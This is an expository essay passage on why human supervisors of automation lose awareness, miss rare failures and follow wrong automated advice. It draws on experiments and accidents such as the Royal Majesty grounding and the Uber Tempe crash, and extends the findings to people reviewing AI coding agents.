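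An Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people, possibly because of a mode error. The pilots used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. According to a presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the crew may have wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed the first setting as "-3.3" and the second as "-33". At a normal approach speed, an angle of 3.3 degrees corresponds to about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended roughly four times as fast as the crew intended. Investigators thought the mix-up likely but could not prove it.

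Passive processing has little to do with an error like this. The crew made an active choice and may have remembered it well, but the aircraft was doing something else. A clearer display should solve the problem if the cause is poor feedback, and later versions of the A320 did show the rate of descent with all four digits. But as the National Research Council panel warned, a better display may not be enough when people lose awareness through passive processing.

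Better displays seem to help operators stay aware, but the evidence is mixed. Endsley cites two large meta-analyses in which operators' awareness improved when automation was more transparent, meaning that they could see what it was doing and why. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also reports that transparency tends to help, but notes that some versions add to the operator's mental work or help with one task and not another. Endsley recommends transparency but warns that it will not help people who rely on the machine and are looking elsewhere.

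### Is lost awareness a cause or only a label?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that many terms in human factors research sound scientific but work like everyday talk. They mainly criticized the term "complacency", but they made the same complaint about "situation awareness". Such terms, they said, replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable processes. They said the terms are also hard to prove wrong, and that researchers apply them to situations very different from the ones in which they arose.

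The danger of circular reasoning is easiest to see after an accident. An investigator may say that the crew flew into the ground because they had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence of that loss. Charles Billings, a specialist in aviation safety, had made a similar point in his opening commentary to Garland and Endsley's 1995 conference volume. He called situation awareness an abstraction in the minds of researchers that nobody can measure, and said that nobody should use it to explain an error because the explanation would be circular.

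Billings still thought the idea was useful for locating a problem. He adopted a distinction between the awareness an operator actually has, the best awareness anyone could attain from the information available, and an ideal match with reality. If expert operators keep falling short of what they could attain, the problem is their training or how the system presents its information. If even a perfect observer would fall short of what the job requires, the designers have left out necessary information.

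Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. All three had served on the National Research Council panel, so they were defending ideas that their own work relied on. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, because they can compare an operator's answers with the facts. Performance also doesn't always reflect awareness. An operator with a poor grasp of the situation may do well while everything is routine, and one who understands it perfectly may still choose the wrong response. They added that the concept is useful for diagnosis, since an operator who doesn't know what is happening needs a different remedy from one who knows but is overloaded.

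The reply succeeds for experiments. Endsley and Kiris questioned people about the situation instead of inferring their awareness from slow decisions, and they found a loss in comprehension but not in perception. They could not have found that pattern if situation awareness were only a label for bad performance. The results could also have contradicted the theory, for example if the people who watched had understood the situation as well as anyone and still been slow.

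Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still holds for much accident analysis. Nobody can stop an accident to question the crew, so an investigator who writes "loss of situation awareness" has usually just restated the outcome. The description becomes informative only when it specifies what the crew didn't know and why, and the general term then adds little. The crew of Flight 401, for example, didn't know their altitude because nobody was looking at the altimeter.

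The experiments show that automation lowers awareness and slows decisions, but they do not show that lower awareness causes the slower decisions. At most, the evidence supports the claim that people who only watch understand the situation less well, and that this is a likely reason, though probably not the only one, why they respond slowly.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argued that AI makes the old problem worse. She added five ironies to those in Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation. The first, that AI was still not very intelligent, was based on the ChatGPT of 2023 and is now dated. The other four don't depend on it, and they become more pressing as AI becomes more capable.

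Operators need a mental model of a system, a working idea of how it behaves, to interpret what they see and predict what comes next. A machine-learning system has no readable rules from which to build such a model, and its behaviour may change after an update. The more capable and adaptable the system is, the harder it is to understand, so people also struggle to recognise its limits and biases and to judge when to use it.

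People who realise they have lost track of a situation usually slow down and look for more information. But people are poor judges of their own awareness, and a system that works well gives them few reminders that they may have lost track. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported letting their minds wander or driving tired. Both beliefs may be partly right. In an earlier study of the car, Endsley found that a driver freed from steering can look around more, so awareness may be better at some moments and worse at others, and drivers can't easily tell which moment they are in.

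Fluent language makes an AI system harder to judge. A conventional instrument may show where a reading came from, how old it is or whether two sensors disagree. A chatbot can obscure all of this in a confident paragraph.

These arguments extrapolate from older automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) had reached a similar conclusion, that people would still struggle to monitor AI as it became more capable, but Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it, so it is not fully independent support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They add that, unlike cockpit automation, an agent usually produces a steady output of plans, reasoning, records of the tools it has used and finished work, often faster than anyone can read it. The user may have all the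 information and still be unable to find the part that matters. Theirs is a position paper, however, and they ran no experiment.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect and misread it.

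The result fits Endsley's claim that people don't notice when their awareness is poor. It also shows that feedback matters a lot, since a visible failure often made people look carefully. But everyone in the study worked with the agent, so the result doesn't show whether people would have understood the code better if they had written it themselves.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) made a similar comparison. Fifty-four people built a web version of a game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited the code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax, so they had to write the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and extended it without the agent. The design is close to that of Endsley and Kiris, except that the agent was taken away, whereas their expert system failed.

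The agent made people more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of their code. Novices who used it submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. The results of the follow-up task, in which people extended their code, are harder to interpret. Agent users did better, apparently because more of them started from a version that worked, but chatbot users did better when the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version.

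That adjustment could mislead, because the agent itself affected who had a working first version. Suppose 25 of 27 agent users finished the game, but only 12 of 27 chatbot users did. Those 12 would probably be the best programmers in their group, and they might outperform the 25 on the follow-up task even if the agent hadn't harmed anyone's understanding. The answers to the questions about the code are therefore better evidence for Endsley's view than the reversed result on the follow-up task.

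They also match the navigation experiment, where people who left the work to a machine lost comprehension first. Passive processing may not be the only reason, though. Participants understood more when the agent had written simpler code, so their understanding depended on how simple the code was as well as on who wrote it.

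## Failure to check machines that rarely fail

The people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment apparently kept looking at the screen but understood less of what they saw. Operators can also miss a failure because they are attending to something else. Raja Parasuraman, the psychologist who sat on the National Research Council panel, is most closely associated with this explanation. He argued that people with several jobs to do give their attention to the ones that seem to need it, and so give less to a machine that has been working reliably.

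### Why people miss rare events

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test to find out how long airborne radar operators could keep a good watch, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. After half an hour they missed many more skips, and their performance stayed poor for the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it completely. People who also had to listen for a telephone did worse overall, but they improved sharply when they received a message urging them to try harder.

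Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reviews 75 years of research and describes the debate in terms of signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. One is low sensitivity, meaning the observer can't easily tell a signal from the background. The other is a strict criterion, meaning the observer wants a lot of evidence before reporting a signal. A tired baggage screener may see a blurred shape less clearly than she did an hour ago, or she may see it just as well but decide it isn't worth stopping the queue.

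In experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter during a watch, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. That same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending because they look away or daydream. This is hard to detect in the results because someone who isn't attending reports no real signals and no false ones, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

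Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when they haven't been watching for long. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a well-known experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory explains why the criterion should shift. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain a signal, and suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. An observer should then report a signal only if the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to arise from a signal as from the background. When *p* is 50%, this ratio is 1, so any evidence that favours a signal is enough. When *p* is 1%, the ratio is 99, and an observer who follows the rule will miss many faint signals. If a miss is 99 times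 as bad as a false alarm, the ratio returns to 1. A missed engine fire is far worse than a needless look at a gauge, so an operator should be much readier to raise the alarm than the rarity of fires alone would suggest.

People also give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and one for how long to search before answering "nothing there". Experience doesn't seem to protect people, since radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

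Caruso and colleagues also review experiments in which rare targets made people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Repeatedly being told that "nothing there" was correct apparently teaches people to expect nothing. An operator who checks a reliable machine and finds it correct every time gets much the same feedback.

Automation handles the common faults and leaves operators only the ones it misses, so they rarely have a fault to detect. People were already bad at this kind of work. The National Research Council listed detecting unexpected, infrequent events among air traffic controllers' weaknesses.

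### The flight simulation experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an earlier, detailed account of the main experiment.

Twenty-four adults worked on three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also watched four gauges representing temperature and pressure, with help from automation. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. If the automation detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation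 missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The researchers told participants that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. They also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Over the whole experiment, people with variable automation caught about 82% of the malfunctions that it missed, and those with constant automation caught about 33%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but their detection rates diverged after that.

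The researchers had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed idea of something when they first meet it and don't revise that idea if the thing keeps appearing in the same way. Participants could settle on an opinion of the automation when its reliability stayed constant, but kept having reasons to reconsider when it varied.

The variable group caught more malfunctions while doing about as well as the constant group with the joystick and the fuel. Both groups responded equally fast to the malfunctions they noticed. This suggests that the people with constant automation had some attention left over that they didn't use to check the gauges. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

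In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor. They caught nearly all of the automation's failures, whether its reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them in the main experiment because other tasks competed for their attention.

This makes the effect different from the one Mackworth found, since his participants only had to watch the clock and still got worse. Much of the difference may come from how long the signals lasted. A skipped step was over in a second, so a participant could miss it in a brief lapse of attention. A faulty gauge stayed wrong for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every few seconds would have caught almost everything.

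The experiment is limited as evidence of complacency. The researchers counted the failures that participants caught but didn't measure how often they looked, so the results can't show whether people checked less often than the failure rate warranted. Checking less may be a sensible response to a machine that usually works. The failures were also far more frequent than in any real cockpit. Even with the better automation, participants had to find two malfunctions every ten minutes.

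In the experiment, constant reliability led to inattention, whether it was high or low. Participants whose automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse than those whose automation caught 56.25%, which surprised the researchers. Later accounts often cite the experiment as proof that people neglect highly reliable machines, but it didn't quite show that.

### Catching a single failure

A supervisor in a real control room may wait months for a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to this in a 1996 experiment that used the same kind of flight simulation but had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people who were also doing the other tasks noticed the failure. They were less likely to notice it when it happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, so the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a clock also appears when people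 supervise automation. Experiments like this produce only one result per person in each session, and half an hour is a very short time to get used to a machine.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied the reliability of the automation and tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. They found that people monitored less well when the system was more reliable. This supports the popular version of Parasuraman's argument better than the 1993 experiment did, because here the level of reliability affected how well people monitored.

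If this holds outside the laboratory, making a machine more reliable can make operators more likely to miss each remaining failure. The improvement can still be worthwhile, because the number of uncaught failures also depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its operators miss 20% of the failures, which leaves 20 uncaught. A better system fails 10 times a year, but its operators have stopped checking carefully and miss 70%, which leaves 7 uncaught.

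Smaller improvements can make things worse. If the new system fails 50 times a year and operators miss half the failures, 25 go uncaught, which is more than before. But operators who used to miss 20% of failures can at worst miss all of them, which is five times the old rate, so a system that fails less than a fifth as often will always leave fewer failures uncaught.

The calculation assumes that an uncaught failure does the same damage under both systems. That may be wrong if a company removes other safeguards because it is counting on a person to watch.

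### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty*, the cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket, left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its compass heading and speed, with no allowance for wind or current. The autopilot couldn't detect the change and went on steering by these estimates.

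Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest. It ran aground at about 10:25 p.m. the next day, roughly 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. (The NTSB says the error lasted more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the voyage up to the grounding, and the cable came loose nearly an hour into it.) Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position. The officers read coordinates from the same display every hour and plotted them on a chart, but none of them noticed the letters until the ship was aground.

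The officers had several checks, but most of them couldn't have revealed the problem. Every hour they plotted the receiver's own positions, so the chart was bound to agree with the receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own calculated position. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they were practically identical. A depth alarm would have warned the officers, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3.

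The ship also had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the satellite receiver at 5 and 6 p.m. and found their positions about a mile apart. So small a gap is hard to reconcile with more than a day of drifting, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

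The NTSB cited Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment in its analysis. The satellite receiver had been very reliable, and the Board thought the officers might have decided that they no longer needed a second source of position. The Board also used Wiener and Curry's (1980) warning that crews can come to treat a backup alarm as their main source of information. The alarm had sounded when the receiver failed on earlier voyages, so the officers could easily have taken its silence to mean that the receiver was working.

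The officers later had evidence from outside the ship's instruments. A buoy they expected to pass never appeared, and the lookouts reported lights that shouldn't have been there. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing, and he told the captain he had seen the buoy. This goes beyond a failure to check, because he had evidence against the electronic map and kept following it.

An accident investigation can't establish that the receiver's reliability caused the officers' inattention. The NTSB also blamed poor training and a badly designed bridge system, and either could have contributed even if the officers weren't complacent. But the ship sailed for more than 33 hours with the warning on a display that its officers read every hour, which is hard to explain unless they had stopped expecting the receiver to fail.

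### Supervising a car

A person supervising a car may have only a few seconds to discover a mistake, while the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes before the crash.

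The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the NTSB's findings. But the software kept changing its classification of her, so it couldn't predict her path. It identified the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator could have seen the pedestrian, since the road was dry and lit by streetlights, but was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

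The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but it also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among its operators. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, and it relied on the operator to stay attentive in a job that gave her almost nothing to do.

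The Tempe car was a prototype, not a highly reliable machine. But the 1993 experiment suggests that people can stop watching even a fairly unreliable system if it keeps behaving in the same way, and a series of uneventful trips could easily have that effect. Parasuraman and his colleagues gave their participants other work and told them to concentrate on it, whereas the Uber operator chose her own distraction, against the requirements of her job. That makes her more blameworthy, but it isn't surprising that a bored supervisor would find something else to look at, and an employer can plan for it.

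Many ordinary drivers now do a similar job in cars that can steer and brake but still need supervision. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. Together they drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot system on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within seconds, and the warnings escalated less often as the weeks passed.

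This could mean that the warnings made them better supervisors, or only that they had learned to satisfy the system. A driver can silence a Tesla's warning by nudging the steering wheel without looking up from her phone. In a companion study of 29 people using a Volvo with a similar system, drivers were more likely to do other things when the system was on than when driving by hand. Both studies are small, and neither can show how many crashes the inattention causes.

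### Supervising a coding agent

Unlike drivers, programmers who review an AI agent's code can examine it for as long as they like, but the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows that they can still miss a great deal. Each of the 36 participants had two tasks with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

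Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager couldn't have used their confidence to decide which code to check again.

Most of the misses happened despite some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required checks, but the checking was often too general to help. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges silently ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35, they produced evidence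 that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

In the flight simulation, a glance at the right gauge was enough, but a programmer has to work out what might be wrong before she knows where to look. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in four of the six tasks, so the study can't show whether a long run of good code makes people check less. Better evidence for that comes from interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand with 12 regular users of AI. One reported examining the system's work at first but becoming "mindless" after seeing that it was doing a good job.

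The experiment gave a hint of how long people stay alert after a failure. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest and 8% in the hardest. The difference between the 50% and 9% rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

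Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, but only 9% of those that came after the failure and then a single success. If the success had only undone the extra care prompted by the failure, the rate should have returned to roughly 39%. Either one good result after a failure reassures people so much that they check less than they did at the start, or the six people in that group happened to do badly.

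## Following automated advice against the evidence

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* kept following the electronic map despite his lookouts' reports. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began a series of experiments on why people do this. They argued that automation bias works like other mental shortcuts, such as taking a high price as a sign of quality. Following the machine saves effort and is usually right, so people keep doing it and look less for other evidence.

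### Students with an imperfect monitor

Someone who misses a fault that a machine did not announce might have missed it without the machine too. Mackworth's participants missed plenty of signals with no automation to blame. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore compared people with and without an automated aid, in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka gives the details in her final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

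Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that was meant to announce each event and tell them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers warned the students that it could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who noticed a conflict knew to trust them over the monitor.

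Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the monitor also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (Skitka's discussion puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.)

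The monitor still helped overall. The table shows how many events students handled correctly. Skitka doesn't report a separate score for unaided students on the events in the third row, but the totals imply that they got nearly all of them right.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
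| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The monitor helped its users get about 11 events right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and led them to get about six wrong that they would otherwise have got right. An employer who cared only about the total would therefore be right to install it. But it also changed which events went wrong: more than half of its users' mistakes fell on the 12 events that the monitor itself got wrong. Their overall score was almost the same as the monitor's own 88 out of 100. If the rare cases that a machine gets wrong are also the dangerous ones, its users can make fewer mistakes overall and still have a worse safety record.

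The students guessed that the monitor announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also underrated the accuracy of its instructions. They still followed most of the wrong ones, so people can rely on a machine too much without overestimating its reliability.

Students who said that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, they said this after the session, so they may have been rationalizing errors they had already made. The monitor did not make the work feel easier or improve anyone's performance with the joystick, so the students don't seem to have put the attention they saved to good use elsewhere.

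In a second experiment, Skitka tested some precautions on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs did no better than individuals, although each co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

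### Professional pilots

Students with a few minutes' practice and nothing at stake may not behave like professionals, so Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Burdick (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator of a highly automated cockpit. At several points the automation failed to carry out a change correctly, such as a change of altitude or heading, and did not alert the pilots. They missed about 55% of these failures.

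In another event, a message warned of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments gave normal readings. Pilots shut the engine down anyway. When they later explained the decision, many remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

The shutdowns are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because it can make sense to act on a warning that is probably false. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine can usually still land safely, while one who ignores a real fire may not. The false memories are harder to excuse. These pilots apparently believed they had checked the warning against other evidence, so an investigator can't learn much by asking an operator whether he did.

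Even experienced pilots can follow automated advice against the evidence. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but the experimenters could not produce the same improvement by telling pilots they would have to justify their performance.

### How trust outruns reliability

Operators seldom know how often a machine fails, so they have to go by how much they trust it. The National Research Council panel listed several things that build this trust. Two, reliability and the ability to work in varied conditions, concern how well the machine performs. The others include familiarity, usefulness, how easily the operator can understand the machine, how clearly it shows what it will do, and how much the operator depends on it.

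Trust can therefore grow without any new evidence that the machine is reliable. A ship's officer who has used the same receiver for years, finds it convenient and has no easy alternative may trust it more each season without learning how it will behave if its antenna comes loose.

Reliance also depends on how confident operators are in their own ability. John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), they found that operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

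People tend to use a decision aid when they trust it more than their own judgement, so they can come to rely on it more without thinking any better of it. Suppose a controller rates her trust in an aid at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in her own judgement at 7. She will tend to work without the aid. If months of light use lower her confidence to 5, she will tend to use it, even though her trust in it is still 6.

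Lee and Moray's finding may explain why Skitka's students followed a monitor they underrated. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, the same rate at which unaided students responded correctly to ordinary events. A student who expected to do no better alone had little reason to overrule it. But nobody asked the students to rate their own ability, and those who doubted an instruction could check a gauge.

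People also expect machines not to make mistakes. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in the early 2000s that people expected an automated adviser to make fewer errors than a human one, before seeing either at work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how this belief affected the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was faulty. Automation bias is unlikely to be the only explanation, because managers who admitted the fault would also have had to admit that they had accused innocent people.

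### Three routes to a commission error

People who follow wrong advice may not have checked it. They may also have seen the contrary evidence and given it too little weight, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick recognised. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people look at the evidence without taking it in.

The participants were engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause, such as a leaking valve. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each of these stayed hidden until they clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could record which ones they opened. They had spent several hours learning the system, and the researchers had warned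 them to check the aid's diagnoses.

In the first experiment, the aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a diagnosis that the readings clearly contradicted. Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid followed that diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Only seven of those 18 had skipped any of the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 11 had opened them all. This was a surprise, because in earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with the same simulation, most people who followed wrong advice had not checked it properly.

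Participants who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, as people do when information conflicts, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than they had when it was right. The second group had apparently kept opening the screens out of habit but stopped comparing the readings with the diagnosis.

To test this, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven participants had followed the aid, and they fell into three groups:

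- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, for reasons he could not clearly explain.

Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Only four of the 77 participants who had rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering.

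These participants may have seen the low reading and then remembered the one they expected, as the pilots remembered signs of a fire. A questionnaire can't show whether they failed to notice the reading or misremembered it. The timings from the first experiment make inattention more likely, but the groups are very small, and the proportions could easily differ in another study. The experiment does show that a record of which screens an operator opened is poor proof that he checked the machine's advice.

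Each route calls for a different remedy. Requiring operators to open every relevant screen might have helped the six who skipped some, but it would not have helped the other five, who had already opened them all.

In the same experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Among participants who worked the full two hours, trust fell sharply after an early failure and took most of the session to recover. Those who had seen an early failure nevertheless kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among those who had seen none.

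This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the programmers in the previous section, whose extra care seemed to vanish after a single success. The life-support experiment is better evidence because it was larger and its failures were more tightly controlled. The tasks also differed. The students knew exactly which readings to open and could keep up the habit with little effort, while the programmers had to devise a new check each time.

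### Attention as a common cause

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people watching gauges and automation bias in people using decision aids. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both arise largely from how people distribute their attention.

Their model begins with an operator's readiness to rely on a machine. This depends on features of the machine, such as its reliability and consistency, and on traits of the operator, such as her attitude to technology and her self-confidence. A heavy workload gives her another reason to attend to something else. She then looks less often at the information she needs to check the machine, or thinks less about what she sees.

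The machine is usually right, so the operator learns that she can save effort without bad consequences, and she becomes more willing to rely on it the next time. When it errs, her inattention can cause either an omission error or a commission error. If she notices a failure, she becomes more attentive again.

The model accounts well for the life-support experiments, since ten of the eleven people who followed wrong advice in the second one had either not looked or apparently not paid attention to what they saw. It also explains why instructions to verify have so little effect. Skitka's students knew they should check, but tracking a moving target with a joystick competed for their attention.

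The part of the model about learning from success has less support. It implies that people should be more likely to follow wrong advice after a long run of good advice than after a short one. In Manzey's second experiment, among participants who had not seen an earlier failure, six of 22 followed the aid's wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after twenty. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that two hours may be too short for carelessness to build up. The readiness to rely on the aid is also hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which leaves the model open to the objection that Dekker and Hollnagel raised against complacency.

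### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air and classifies them as friendly, unknown or hostile from their position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. In automatic mode, it fires on a threat unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and a person gives the order to fire.

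According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a target that the system had misidentified. The operator could have refused but, in effect, passed on the system's decision.

Kahn and colleagues mainly blame how the Army used the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a crew under attack by a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and did little to develop judgement. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason for confidence, and they had learned to react fast and trust the system "without question". A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the displays, the software and the operating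 rules.

It is less clear that the Patriot crews ignored contrary evidence, as the students and pilots did. A crew sees an aircraft mainly through the system's display. If the system has misidentified the aircraft, much of the information on the screen may come from the same source as the error, just as the position on the *Royal Majesty*'s chart came from the faulty receiver. An operator with seconds to act and nothing independent to consult can do little more than approve. To the extent that the crews were in that situation, their approval meant little, and the shootings are only weak evidence about their psychology.

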